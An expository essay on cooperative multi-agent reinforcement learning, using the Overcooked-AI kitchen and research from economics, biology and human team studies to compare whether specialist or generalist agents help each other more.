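# Specialist and generalist agents in cooperative teams, and how the breadth of their roles affects mutual help

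## Roles, rewards and what counts as help

In cooperative multi-agent learning, several artificial agents learn by trial and error to carry out a shared task. Their designers can train each agent for one part of the task or for all of it. This choice affects how fast the team works, determines what an agent can do for a partner that has fallen behind, and may change what the agent gains by helping. A simulated kitchen is the most convenient setting for observing these effects.

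### Two cooks and a soup

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, to test how well artificial agents work with people. Two cooks move about a small grid of floor tiles and counters. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish, carry it to the serving area, and repeat until time runs out. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever it faces, for example to take an onion from the pile or put it on a counter. Each cook can hold only one thing at a time. Later experiments have added tomatoes and shorter recipes, but the work is much the same.

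*Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2025) illustrates two sensible ways for two cooks to make soup as a team. In one team, the first cook puts ingredients in the pot, and the second fetches bowls and serves. In the other, each cook makes whole soups, from the first onion to serving, and works almost independently. The paper compares these teams to restaurants, where a fine dining kitchen has one person for sauces and another for roasts, while fry cooks all grill and assemble. Which team makes more soup depends on the kitchen, especially on whether two cooks can do the same job at once without waiting for a pot.

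A *role* is a recurring set of subtasks within the shared task, such as fetching ingredients or serving. *Role breadth* is the number of a task's roles that an agent has trained for and can perform. A *specialist* performs one role or a small part of the subtasks. A *generalist* can perform every role and does so in practice.

A cook may know how to serve but never do it, because its partner always stands nearer the serving area. To an onlooker that cook is a specialist, though its role breadth is two. Mieczkowski and colleagues use a stricter formal definition, in which a specialist has zero probability of taking any action outside its own subset. A cook that fits this definition will leave a finished soup in the pot if the server never comes.

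### How the cooks learn

Nobody writes the cooks' behaviour by hand. Each cook has a *policy*, a rule (usually a neural network) that takes what the cook observes and returns a probability for each possible action. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy by trial and error: the cook acts, a reward arrives or fails to arrive, and the training algorithm makes the actions that preceded reward more probable. The quantity to maximise is the expected discounted return, the average over many runs of

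r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number somewhat below 1, makes late rewards count for less. Take γ = 0.99. A soup worth 20 points then counts for about 12.1 if it is fifty steps away and about 13.4 if it is forty steps away. Anything that brings the soup forward has a value for training to reinforce, and help can be one of those things. Talk of an agent's "reasons" to help is shorthand for this: an agent has a reason to help when helping raises its own expected return.

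A cooking agent needs a partner to train with, and the easiest one to provide is a copy of itself, an arrangement called *self-play*. Mieczkowski and colleagues use the term a little more loosely, for two separate agents that learn side by side. In both cases, the same training process produces the agent and its partner, and the partner soon becomes very predictable.

Overcooked-AI gives both cooks the 20 points for a soup, whoever served it. This is a *shared reward*, in which all agents receive the same amount for the team's result. With *separate rewards*, each agent receives its own. If only the cook who served the soup received the 20 points, a cook who spent time filling the pot for a partner would earn nothing from it unless the partner returned the favour. A task is *mixed-motive* when the agents' separate rewards partly agree and partly conflict. That kitchen would be mixed-motive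 because both cooks need soups, but each would rather be the one to serve them.

Cooks that share a reward have no reason to compete over who serves, but a cook that stands in a corner for the whole game receives as much as one that does the work. In practice, however, cooks in a "shared reward" experiment may receive small individual rewards for particular jobs early in training. Beginners rarely produce a soup, so Mieczkowski and colleagues gave each cook extra rewards for useful steps, such as adding an onion that the pot still needed. They reduced these extras to zero over the first 2.5 million of 10 million time steps. Carroll and colleagues did something similar.

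### One network, two specialists

Designers of such teams often use *parameter sharing*, in which one neural network serves as the policy of every agent. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) explain that sharing shortens training by reducing the number of parameters to train, but they also found that its effectiveness depends heavily on the environment.

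Cooks that share a network can specialise if the network is told which cook it is controlling. Without that information, the same observation must lead to the same probabilities of action for both cooks, so one would expect generalists rather than, say, a cook and a server. Cooks in different parts of the room do observe different things, though, and may do different jobs for as long as they stay there. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call telling the network which agent it controls "agent indication" and prove that it removes the restriction.

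The proof is short. Attach to every observation a label for the agent that made it. An observation ω becomes the pair (ω, 1) when it comes from the first cook and (ω, 2) when it comes from the second. No input can now belong to both cooks, so a single policy may treat the two cases as entirely different situations. For any pair of separate policies π₁ and π₂, there is then one policy π such that

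π((ω, i), a) = πᵢ(ω, a)

for each cook i, every observation ω and every action a. Put an empty-handed cook in the middle of the floor: with label 1 the network sends it to the onions, and with label 2 to the bowls.

This shows what a single policy can express, but not whether training will find it. Li, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive parameter sharing for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, report that when agents have different identities or tasks, plain parameter sharing makes it hard to learn strategies that differ enough. Separate networks do not guarantee specialists either. Mieczkowski and colleagues trained two independent agents that were free to diverge, and in many kitchens both learned to do everything. The number of agents a network controls is therefore a poor guide to how broad their roles are.

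Two other kinds of breadth are easily confused with role breadth. The first is the range of partners an agent can work with. Carroll and colleagues observed that their self-play agents became "very specialized", meaning specialised in their partners' habits rather than in a task such as fetching onions or serving. In a layout with two pots, the agents had learned to use only the top one. When paired with a person who had decided to fill the bottom pot, an agent stood waiting for the person to deliver a soup from the top one. It would have specialised in this way however many steps of the recipe it could perform. Researchers commonly test this kind of breadth by cross-play, which *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes as pairing models that trained independently of each other.

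The range of environments an agent can work in is separate from the range of roles it can fill. Carroll and colleagues trained separate agents for each of their five kitchens, so an agent that could do every job in one kitchen had no training in the others. They suggested training a single agent on arbitrary layouts as a further experiment, because it might have to learn more general ways of coordinating. An agent may well be a generalist in its role and still be unable to work with an unfamiliar partner or in a new kitchen.

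### Supplying and stepping in

*Help* is an action that advances a partner's part of the work and takes the helper's time or effort. The amount varies a good deal and can be close to nothing.

A cook *supplies* its partner when it helps from within its own role, by handing over an item or a piece of information that the partner needs. In Counter Circuit, one of the original kitchens, a path runs around a central counter. A cook can carry each onion the long way around to the pot, or save walking by setting it on the counter for a partner on the other side. A cook *steps in* when it does part of its partner's role. For example, if the soup is ready and the server is stuck at the far end of a passage, the onion cook can stop its own work, fetch a bowl and serve. Only stepping in requires an ability outside the helper's own role, so a cook that can handle nothing but onions can supply them but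 can't step in to serve.

In a team of generalists nobody owns a role, so the "partner's part" has to mean whatever the partner has under way. By this definition, a cook who adds the third onion to a soup that the other cook began is stepping in. Help becomes *mutual* when it goes in both directions over time, for example when one cook passes onions across the counter and the other passes bowls back.

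Experimenters can count how often one agent supplies another. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, describe every action by the facts that must be true before it and the facts it makes true. They then look for pairs of actions by different agents in which the first action makes true something the second requires. The first agent is the giver and the second the receiver. For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter and another picks it up. If nobody picks it up, it has not advanced anyone's work and there is no pair. A pair counts as constructive only if the object ends up in the finished result and does not come back to the giver in the same state, which excludes two cooks passing one onion back and forth across a counter.

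The method captures help better when one agent supplies an object to another than when it steps in to do the other's task. When the onion cook serves a soup in place of a blocked partner, it puts down no object for that partner to pick up, so the method may record no giver or receiver for the most valuable act in the game.

### Coordination and forced cooperation

Some of what makes a team run smoothly is not help. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) separates three problems that agents face in a kitchen, using a salad as the example. They can divide the work, with one chopping the tomato while the other chops the lettuce. If only one can use the knife and only the other can reach the tomatoes, they must work together on the same subtask. In either case they have to keep out of each other's way, because in these kitchens two agents that try to move into the same space both stay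 where they are.

Keeping out of a partner's way is coordination rather than help, because a cook that only avoids collisions does none of its partner's work and provides nothing that work needs. Waiting for a partner to clear a doorway is a borderline case, since the cook gives up a step and the partner gets through sooner. Dividing the subtasks is also coordination. Two people who chop different vegetables finish in half the time without helping each other chop.

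Cooperation that the task forces can look exactly like help. Biswas and colleagues distinguish *required* cooperation, where the team cannot reach the goal unless every member takes part, from *non-required* cooperation, where one member could do the whole job alone. Forced Coordination, another of the original kitchens, requires cooperation because neither cook can serve a dish alone. When one cook hands over an onion there, it advances the partner's work and fits the definition of supplying. But it is weak evidence of a general tendency to help, because any pair that has earned a single point must have handed something over. Passing an onion across the counter in Counter Circuit is more informative, because the giver could have walked around with it instead.

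### The specialisation index

To compare teams one needs a number for how far the agents' jobs differ. Mieczkowski and colleagues take it from behaviour. They let the trained cooks play and count seven high-level actions: picking up onions, placing onions in the pot, the same two for tomatoes, picking up bowls, moving soup from pot to bowl, and serving. Walking and waiting do not enter the count. Dividing each cook's counts by that cook's own total gives two distributions, P₁ and P₂. The *specialisation index* is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them, which measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two, M = ½(P₁ + P₂):

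index = ½ KL(P₁‖M) + ½ KL(P₂‖M)

where KL(P‖M) is the sum, over all actions a, of P(a) × log₂[P(a)/M(a)], and an action that a cook never takes contributes nothing to that cook's sum.

Suppose there are only two actions, placing onions and serving. If both cooks split their actions evenly between the two, then P₁, P₂ and M are the same, every logarithm is log₂ 1 = 0, and the index is 0. The index is also 0 for any other split that both cooks share.

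If the first cook only places onions and the second only serves, the average M gives placing onions and serving a probability of 0.5 each. Each cook takes its one action with probability 1, so each term is 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1, and the index is 1.

If the first cook instead places onions 75% of the time and serves 25%, while the second does the reverse, M is again half and half. For the first cook, the sum is 0.75 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.5, or about 0.439 − 0.250 = 0.189. The second cook's sum is the same by symmetry, so the index is about 0.19.

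That is low for two cooks who each spend three quarters of their actions on their own speciality, because the index rises slowly at first and steeply as they near complete specialisation. Mieczkowski and colleagues call a team specialist at 0.5 or above, which in this two-action kitchen requires a split of about 89 to 11. The range from 0 to 1 depends on having two agents and using base-2 logarithms. With three agents whose actions do not overlap at all, the same formula gives about 1.58.

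The index measures difference between agents and has no term for help. In a kitchen with tomatoes that the recipe does not call for, one cook might make onion soups from start to finish while the other picks up a single tomato and then stands still for the rest of the game. Each cook's counts are divided by that cook's own total, so the one tomato makes up 100% of the second cook's distribution. The two distributions do not overlap, and the index is 1, its maximum. A cook that took no high-level action would have no distribution to compare, and Mieczkowski and colleagues excluded such runs, but a single pickup is enough for a run to be included. An index of 0 does not show whether the cooks help each other either, since two cooks who make their soups alone get that result, as do two who take equal turns passing each other onions.

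The index therefore cannot settle whether specialists or generalists help more, and there are three main views. The dependence view is that specialists help each other more, because an agent that cannot finish the task alone earns nothing unless its partner's part gets done. The ability view is that generalists help more, because only an agent that can do its partner's job can take it over when something goes wrong. The reward view is that agents of either kind help when helping raises their own return, and not otherwise.

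## The case that specialists help each other more

On the dependence view, a cook that handles only onions loses whenever the server falls behind, so it benefits from helping the server keep up. The server benefits from helping the cook for the same reason. Narrow roles therefore give each agent a self-interested reason to help the other, even without affection or a promise of repayment.

This view matters most when agents are rewarded separately, because a shared reward gives every agent an interest in its partner's work whatever their roles. Suppose every soup earns 10 points for the cook that filled the pot and 10 for the cook that served it. If an onion specialist fills the pot nearest the server instead of the one nearest the onions, it loses walking time worth 2 points, but the server saves enough time to serve one more soup. The specialist earns 10 points from that soup, for a net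 gain of 8. Suppose instead that two generalists each make and serve whole soups. If one spent 2 points' worth of time fetching a bowl for the other, the partner would finish an extra soup and gain 20 points, while the helper would lose 2.

### Exchange and solidarity

Economists made a version of this argument long before AI agents existed. In *Division of labour as key driver of social evolution* (2025), Taborsky, Fewell and colleagues trace praise of divided labour back to Plato and Xenophon, and credit Adam Smith with the claim that it raised production more than any other factor in human history. Smith also offered an explanation of why people who divide their work serve each other. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he reasoned that someone who makes only pins needs help from many people every day and cannot befriend them all, but the butcher and the baker still supply dinner because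 it is in their own interest to sell it.

An agent that could do everything may still gain by narrowing its role and relying on a partner. David Ricardo's 1817 example of trade in cloth and wine illustrates this. England needs 100 men for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth and 120 to make a certain quantity of wine. Portugal is better at both, needing only 90 men for the cloth and 80 for the wine. But if they exchange these quantities one for one, Portugal gets its cloth for the work of 80 men instead of 90, and England gets its wine for the work of 100 instead of 120.

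But people who trade with each other don't necessarily help each other. A baker who sells bread to a pin maker need not help when the pin maker falls ill. In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), the sociologist Émile Durkheim tried to explain how exchange could lead to help. He distinguished "mechanical" solidarity, which binds people who resemble each other, from "organic" solidarity, which binds people who depend on each other's different work, as the organs of a body do. He did not think self-interest alone could produce organic solidarity, because people whose interests align today may be in conflict tomorrow. He thought lasting cooperation also needed rules and a sense of obligation, which he expected to grow out of regular dealings between people in different occupations.

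### Fitness interdependence

Biologists have a more exact version of the argument. *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence* (Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues, 2018) defines *fitness interdependence* as the degree to which organisms influence each other's success in replicating their genes. It draws partly on biologist Gilbert Roberts's 2005 model of the "stake" one individual has in another. Kinship creates a stake, as do having children together, fighting in the same unit and pooling risk. Maasai herders, for example, pool risk through partnerships in which each gives the other livestock in times of need without expecting repayment.

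The arithmetic, which *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* sets out, is simple. A helper pays a cost c to give a partner a benefit b, and some of the partner's gain comes back to the helper as a secondary benefit. Helping pays when the secondary benefit exceeds the cost. If s is the fraction of the partner's gain that comes back, the condition is

s × b > c

In the kitchen, the onion specialist had c = 2, b = 10 and s = 1, because it gained a point for every point the server gained from the extra soup. The generalist had s = 0, so it could not have gained from helping, however much its partner benefited.

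*Cooperating to show that you care* lists other names that researchers have given this principle, including "vested interests" and "irreplaceability". Irreplaceability is the most relevant to specialists, because an agent has more reason to keep a partner functioning when nobody else can do the partner's job. The partner does not have to return the favour or even know about it, as long as it keeps doing whatever benefits the helper.

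Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012) propose in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* that early humans came to depend on foraging together, which gave each of them a direct interest in the others' well-being. Their model is the Stag Hunt, in which each hunter can catch a hare alone or give up the hare to hunt a stag with a partner. A stag is much better food, but catching one takes more than one hunter. A hunter who relies on stags therefore has good reason to help a partner who is injured or hungry.

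However, the hunters in the Stag Hunt don't have to do different jobs. Two people who pull on the same net depend on each other completely. Likewise, the layout of the Forced Coordination kitchen would make the cooks depend on each other even if both had learned every job. The hypothesis therefore supports the claim that dependence leads to help, but not the claim that narrow roles create dependence.

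Roles do make a difference when a team has more members than the job needs. Tomasello and colleagues point out that hunters are tempted to hang back if enough others will kill the stag and everyone eats. If each hunter has a job that nobody else does, the hunt fails when any one of them hangs back. *Evolutionary multiplayer games on graphs with edge diversity* describes a similar effect in a mathematical model where players belong to different types and a group benefits only if at least one player of each type contributes. At first this division of labour lowers the average payoff of contributors and defectors alike, because the condition for producing a benefit is stricter. But a contributor has already met the requirement for its own type, while a defector depends on another player of that type to meet it. When each player has few companions of its own type, defectors' payoffs fall much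 more than contributors' do, and cooperation does better in the long run.

### Farmers who learn to barter

Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents with different productive skills would discover exchange. In their game, Fruit Market, five Apple Farmers and five Banana Farmers move around a map of fruit trees for 1,000 time steps. An Apple Farmer on a ripe apple tree has a 100% chance per step of harvesting two apples, but on a banana tree it has only a 5% chance of harvesting two bananas. But it gets 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. Banana Farmers have the same numbers reversed. Each agent has its own network and learns only from its own reward.

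The agents can advertise offers, such as one apple for two bananas, with up to three fruits on each side. When two players within four tiles of each other make compatible offers, the game swaps the fruit automatically. The agents soon learned to trade. Apple Farmers grew apples and ate bananas, and Banana Farmers did the opposite. Where the two kinds of tree were equally common, they settled on three apples for three bananas. Where apple trees were twice as common, they traded three apples for two bananas.

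Trade depended on the experimenters' design choices. When they replaced the offers with plain actions for dropping a fruit or giving it to the nearest player, the agents tried these actions briefly and then stopped using them. A player who hands over an apple under those rules may get nothing back, whereas the automatic swap makes theft impossible. Trade also largely disappeared when the penalty for walking was 1 point per tile instead of a quarter of a point, and agents with an older learning algorithm never learned to trade.

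Hunger also affected whether the farmers traded. In the standard game, a player that has not eaten for 30 steps loses 1 point per step until it eats, which gives farmers a reason to carry spare fruit. Without this penalty, the farmers hardly traded. The Apple Farmers mostly gathered bananas for themselves, slowly, and the population earned much less in total than it had with trade. When the experimenters kept hunger switched off but cut each farmer's skill at the other crop from 5% to zero, trade appeared, although later than in the standard game.

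This comparison varies little besides role breadth. Even a small ability to do the other farmer's job stopped the agents from trading, and they began to trade when it was removed. But farmers with the 5% skill had traded well under the hunger penalty, so trade did not require complete dependence.

The mechanism also differs somewhat from the one the dependence view describes. Johanson and colleagues attribute much of the result to what the agents held while they were still exploring. A farmer that can harvest only apples always has some apples to try offering, while one that goes after bananas has little that a Banana Farmer wants. The agents also learned to trade one fruit for the other, with both sides receiving fruit at the same moment, and they had abandoned the only action that would have let them give fruit away. The experiment is good evidence that narrow roles lead to trade, but very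 little evidence that a specialist will help a partner who has nothing to offer at that moment.

### Bacteria that supply each other

Bacteria don't bargain, so they can be used to test dependence without prices. *Evolution of specialized microbial cooperation in dynamic fluids* (Uppal and Vural, 2019) simulates microbes that can secrete two substances that help any nearby microbe grow. Generalists secrete both, specialists secrete one, and "cheaters" secrete neither. Secreting either substance slows the producer's own growth, and all the microbes release a waste that harms those around them. Mutations switch either secretion on or off.

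In one version of the model, a microbe needs both substances. If their local concentrations are c₁ and c₂, its growth rate is

a × c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + k) − harm from waste − cost of its own secretions

where a is the maximum benefit and k sets how quickly the benefit levels off. The product c₁c₂ is zero if either substance is missing. In the other version, the sum c₁ + c₂ takes its place, so more of one substance makes up for less of the other.

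Making each secretion slows growth, and a specialist makes only one of the two that a generalist makes. A specialist mutant in a group of generalists therefore outgrows its neighbours while feeding on what they produce. Uppal and Vural call such specialists "half-cheaters". A full cheater, which makes neither secretion, outgrows the specialists in the same way. Without spatial structure or flow, cheaters take over and the whole population dies out.

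Clumping can prevent this. Under some conditions, the microbes gather in groups that grow, break apart and start new groups. Cooperation survives if the groups break apart faster than cheaters arise and spread within them.

In simulations where both substances were essential, generalists outcompeted specialists when secretion was a heavy burden, even though generalists had to secrete both. The burden kept groups of generalists small and sparse, so they broke up before cheating mutants could take over, while cheaters overran the larger, denser groups of specialists. Specialists did better when the burden was light, when the substances were very beneficial and when waste spread quickly, which let them live close together without poisoning each other. A steady shearing flow also helped specialists by breaking up their groups faster. In a simulated pipe, however, generalists occupied the edges,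 where shear was strongest.

The conditions that favour specialists can also drive them extinct. When the benefit was large or waste spread quickly, and secretion costs were moderate, cheaters spread through the groups faster than the groups could divide, and the population died out. Raising the secretion cost further could prevent this by keeping the specialists' groups small.

These results support one part of the dependence view. Groups containing both kinds of specialist in equal numbers appeared only when both substances were essential. When one could replace the other, specialists mostly formed groups of a single kind, with no exchange between kinds. But the simulation does not support the idea that specialists are individually more helpful. A generalist provides its neighbours with two substances and a specialist with only one, and specialism spreads because the specialist has stopped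 making the other substance.

### When a partner is hard to replace

According to the dependence view, an agent gains by keeping an essential partner productive. But the agent may gain more by withholding its work until the partner accepts worse terms. If the server can get onions from only one cook, that cook can demand most of the reward for each soup, and the server's best option may be to agree.

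Terms of trade can become uneven even when neither side has a built-in advantage. In one version of Fruit Market, Johanson and colleagues added an action for accepting another player's offer directly. The Banana Farmers came to make all the offers, sometimes asking two apples for one banana, and the Apple Farmers accepted them. Banana Farmers earned almost 1,500 points per game and Apple Farmers just over 1,000. Scarcity can also make terms uneven. *Evolution of heritable behavioural differences* models populations that face a task with two costly parts, in which specialisation evolves more easily when those with the scarcer strategy get more of the benefit. The extra reward that a sole supplier can get may therefore help produce specialists.

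Defenders of the view can reply that withholding also hurts the one who withholds. An onion cook earns nothing while refusing to fill the pot, or after driving the server away. Even the worse-paid Apple Farmers earned about as much as they had before the new action, when the two roles earned roughly the same. Both sides can bargain hard over the gains and still supply each other.

An experiment with chimpanzees suggests that the reply holds only if agents consider their long-term interest. Tomasello and colleagues describe a task in which two chimpanzees could pull in a platform of food only if both pulled at once. Pairs often succeeded when the food lay in two piles. When it lay in a single pile, the dominant animal often took everything, its partner lost interest, and cooperation broke down over repeated trials. The dominant chimpanzee depended entirely on its partner's help but still did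 not leave it enough food to make another attempt worthwhile. Three-year-old children, given a similar task, worked together readily with either arrangement.

The usual protection against such partners is to leave them. In Tomasello and colleagues' account, early humans controlled cheating by choosing whom to forage with. Specialists may find this difficult, because being unable to replace a partner gives an agent a stake in that partner but also makes leaving harder. Aktipis and colleagues leave open whether limits on leaving raise the gains from exploitation enough to destabilise cooperation. Durkheim similarly did not expect solidarity to come from a "forced" division of labour, in which people hold roles they cannot freely refuse.

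Dependence can also be one-sided. An onion cook who supplies three servers loses little if one of them stops work, while each server loses everything if the onion cook stops. Under the stake principle, the servers should then help the onion cook and get hardly any help in return. Defenders of the view can limit their claim to partners who need each other about equally, but role breadth alone does not ensure equal need.

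Human cooperation may have begun with one-sided dependence. Sarah Hrdy and Kristen Hawkes traced human cooperative skills to infants' need to win care from adults, in contrast to the hypothesis that these skills arose from foraging. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017) try to reconcile the two accounts in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*. Infants need their carers far more than their carers need them, yet most of the help goes to the infants. A division of labour cannot explain this pattern, though kinship can explain much of it, as the biological theory allows.

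Even a strong mutual stake may not determine who helps. *Helping in humans and other animals* notes that interdependence can turn a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does best by refusing to help, into either a game where helping is always the better choice or a snowdrift game. In a snowdrift game, two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift both want the road clear, but each would rather the other did the digging. Specialists are likely to meet this problem with work that belongs to neither role. For example, if an object blocks a doorway and both need it gone, either may wait for the other to move it.

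Finally, dependence affects behaviour only if something in the agent responds to it. People can respond to a belief about their situation. *Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic* cites research in which people who saw their outcomes as tied together were more likely to help each other in times of need. Aktipis and colleagues point out that such beliefs can be false. A reinforcement learner without a model of its partner has to find a helpful action by chance and then connect it with a reward that may arrive many steps later. The farmers failed to trade when there was no hunger, which shows that agents can fail to discover that they have a great deal to gain from each other.

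### Sharing before specialising

On the dependence view, narrow roles cause help. Kreider, Janzen and colleagues (2022), in *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour*, show that help can also cause narrow roles. They simulated groups of 100 identical animals that either forage or do other work, modelled as nursing. Each animal starts with a nutrition level of 50 and loses 1 unit per time step. It forages when its level falls below a threshold of about 50, and each trip takes five steps and brings back 10 units of food.

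An animal uses 5 units on a foraging trip and gains 10. If it keeps all the food, it comes home better fed than it left, so it nurses until it is hungry again. If it shares equally with a nurse, it keeps 5 units, which only replaces what the trip used, so it soon forages again. The nurse receives 5 units and uses 5 while processing them, so it is no hungrier than before and tends to stay at home. Small random errors in how the animals judge their own hunger are enough to start some of them foraging and others nursing.

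Kreider and colleagues measured the outcome with an index based on how often an animal repeats its previous task:

D = q / (p₁² + p₂²) − 1

where q is the proportion of choices that repeat the previous task, and p₁ and p₂ are the overall shares of the two tasks. When both tasks are equally common, D is −1 for strict alternation, 0 for random choice and 1 for complete specialisation. Without sharing, D was −1. With equal sharing it was about 0.6, which corresponds to repeating the same task about 80% of the time.

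Roles were sharper when food was shared less equally. When dominant or better-fed animals took more of the food, D reached 1. When hungrier animals received more, the most generous rule, division of labour was weak. The foragers got nothing back, because nursing brings them no benefit in the model. A team can therefore have perfect specialists and a constant flow of food between them without any mutual help. The sharing does not need to be altruistic either, since foragers could just leave food in the nest and others could eat it.

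This order of events is consistent with Smith's view that people's readiness to barter came first and gradually gave rise to the division of labour. He also thought that differences in talent often resulted from different occupations. A defender of the dependence view can likewise argue that sharing produces roles, roles create dependence, and dependence then gives each side a reason to keep sharing. Kreider and colleagues similarly suggest that a division of labour that arose by accident can be the starting point for later evolution. But roles would create dependence only if the animals lost the ability to do each other's work. In the simulation they never lose it, and a nurse that nobody feeds goes out to forage.

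## The case that generalists help each other more

When the server gets stuck, an onion specialist may have good reason to serve the soup but be unable to. According to the ability view, this inability is the main limit on help in teams with narrow roles.

### From broad roles to mutual help

A generalist can supply a partner as a specialist does, though perhaps less skilfully, and it can also step in.

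An agent that has done a job should also notice trouble in that job more easily. A cook that has served soup knows that a finished soup shouldn't sit in the pot for long, while one that has only handled onions may see nothing wrong with leaving it there. Team researchers call knowledge of other members' jobs *interpositional knowledge*.

Agents with the same abilities can also return a favour in kind. Suppose that stepping in costs the helper 2 points and saves the partner 10, and that each cook gets into trouble about equally often. If w is the probability that the partner will return the favour later, a cook that cares only about its own score should help when

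w × 10 > 2

A chance above one in five that help will be returned is enough to give generalists a selfish reason to help, even if each makes its own soups and has no direct stake in the other's. Specialists can repay each other too, as the apple and banana farmers did, but they cannot take turns doing each other's jobs. If all of this is right, broad roles should lead agents to help each other in both directions.

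### When a worker fails or conditions change

A small calculation shows how much flexibility can be worth. Suppose that each of two cooks breaks down for a whole game with probability p, independently of the other. Two specialists produce one unit of soup if both are working and nothing otherwise, so their expected output is (1 − p)². Two generalists lose a fraction d of their output because neither has practised any one job as much, but if one breaks down, the other still produces half of what the pair would have made. Their expected output is

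(1 − d) × [(1 − p)² + ½ × 2p(1 − p)] = (1 − d)(1 − p)

Generalists therefore do better whenever d is smaller than p. If each cook has a 10% chance of breaking down and breadth reduces output by 5%, the specialists average 0.81 units and the generalists 0.855.

However, the surviving generalist may not have helped anybody. If the cooks were making separate soups, it carries on with its own. The team copes with the breakdown because neither cook needed the other, which is a different advantage from the one proposed under the ability view.

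Changing conditions can also favour broad roles. *The Influence of Training and Structure Transitioning On Command and Control Team* (Ilgen and Hollenbeck, 2002) describes an experiment in which 320 people in 80 teams defended an airspace in a computer simulation. Some teams had narrow roles, divided by function. In the others, every member had one of each of four kinds of vehicle and had to learn to use them all. The broad roles worked better when aircraft could come from anywhere. When all the aircraft came from the north-west and flew south-east, the narrow roles worked better, because teams with broad roles had critical vehicles stationed too far from the action. The broad roles were also harder, and members' general cognitive ability was related to performance only in those roles.

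This experiment varied role breadth directly, but Ilgen and Hollenbeck report its effect on performance, not on help. Their theory suggests that generalists would help each other less. They argue that coordination and mutual support matter more in narrow, interdependent roles, while people in broad roles need to concentrate on their own complicated jobs and have less need to talk to each other. The same may be true of two generalist cooks making soups in parallel.

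Factories face a similar choice when deciding how many jobs to teach each worker. UC San Diego's *Cross Training* summarises a 2004 study by Bokhorst, Slomp and Molleman, who simulated manufacturing teams under different training policies and measured how long work took to complete and how evenly it was divided. They found that the best policy depended on whether production lines were arranged in parallel, in series or as a job shop.

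### Teaching people each other's jobs

*Cross-training* teaches team members about one another's jobs. They hear the other jobs explained in *positional clarification*, watch them being done in *positional modelling*, and practise them in *positional rotation*.

In *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Functioning*, Volpe, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (1996) randomly assigned 80 male undergraduates to training with or without cross-training, and to a high or low workload. Cross-training improved teamwork, communication and performance. In a follow-up, *The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning*, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues (1998) studied 40 three-person teams on a simulated radar task and found that rotation was effective.

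These results fit the ability view, but cross-trained teams could have done better only because members knew what to tell each other and when. If the gains came from members stepping in for overloaded partners, cross-training should matter more under a high workload. Volpe and colleagues predicted that workload would change the effect of cross-training, but they did not find that it did.

Sabella (2000), in *The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance*, looked at help more directly. He put 135 psychology undergraduates in 45 three-person teams that flew missions in a helicopter simulation, and cross-trained some of them by clarification or modelling. Cross-training made members' *mental models*, their pictures of how the team worked, more accurate and more alike. Teams whose members helped each other more, and better, performed better. More accurate mental models predicted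 better coordination, but neither their accuracy nor their similarity predicted how much or how well members helped each other.

That is a problem for the claim that knowing a partner's job leads to help. A defender can reply that the claim is about agents that have done the job, while Sabella's participants only heard about the other jobs or watched them. That is reasonable, since someone who has only seen a demonstration may recognise a problem and still be unable to fix it. But the argument then depends mostly on agents' ability to do a partner's job, rather than their understanding of it.

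Cross-training sometimes fails. In *Cross-training in virtual teams*, Pryor compared two kinds of cross-training, rotation and clarification, with training in one's own role alone and found no effect on team performance. The cross-training also did not increase members' knowledge of their teammates' roles, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of that knowledge. Pryor suggests that participants may have had too much to absorb, or that the training was too weak.

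### Swapping jobs with a robot

In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) adapted rotation for a person and an industrial robot. In the finished task, the person places screws in three positions and the robot drills them. Some people like to place all the screws first, while others want each one drilled before they place the next.

The robot chose its actions from two sets of numbers. One was T(s, a, s′), the probability that the workbench would go from state s to state s′ after the robot took action a, which depended on what the person did next. The other was R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s. The training, in a virtual environment, alternated between two phases:

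1. The person placed screws and the robot drilled. The robot updated T from what the person did.
2. They swapped jobs. Each time the person drilled, the robot added a fixed bonus to R for that action in that state.

After each round, the robot recalculated which actions would earn it the most reward. In the comparison group, the person always placed screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad.

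Nikolaidis and Shah randomly assigned 36 people to the two groups. After training, the robot's plan matched 96% of the drilling actions that people in the role-swapping group wanted, against 75% in the comparison group. They then measured how smoothly people worked with the real robot, using the 20 participants who preferred to place the next screw while the robot drilled the previous one. Those who had swapped roles stood idle for 7.2 seconds on average, compared with 10.2 seconds for the others, and their robot was idle for half as long. They also rated the robot as more trustworthy.

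The robot learned what to expect of the person while watching the person work, so the experiment does not prove that a robot understands a job better after doing it. The swap mainly let the person demonstrate the drilling, which may simply be a better way to teach a robot than grading it. In the final task, the person and the robot each kept to one job, and neither stepped in for the other. The experiment is evidence that swapping roles makes partners easier to predict, which could make help easier to give, but it did not measure help.

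### Backing up an overloaded teammate

Researchers who study human teams call help with a teammate's work *backing up*. The definition in UC San Diego's *Team Monitoring/Backup Behavior* includes coaching a teammate, helping them with an action, and stepping in to take over a task and complete it.

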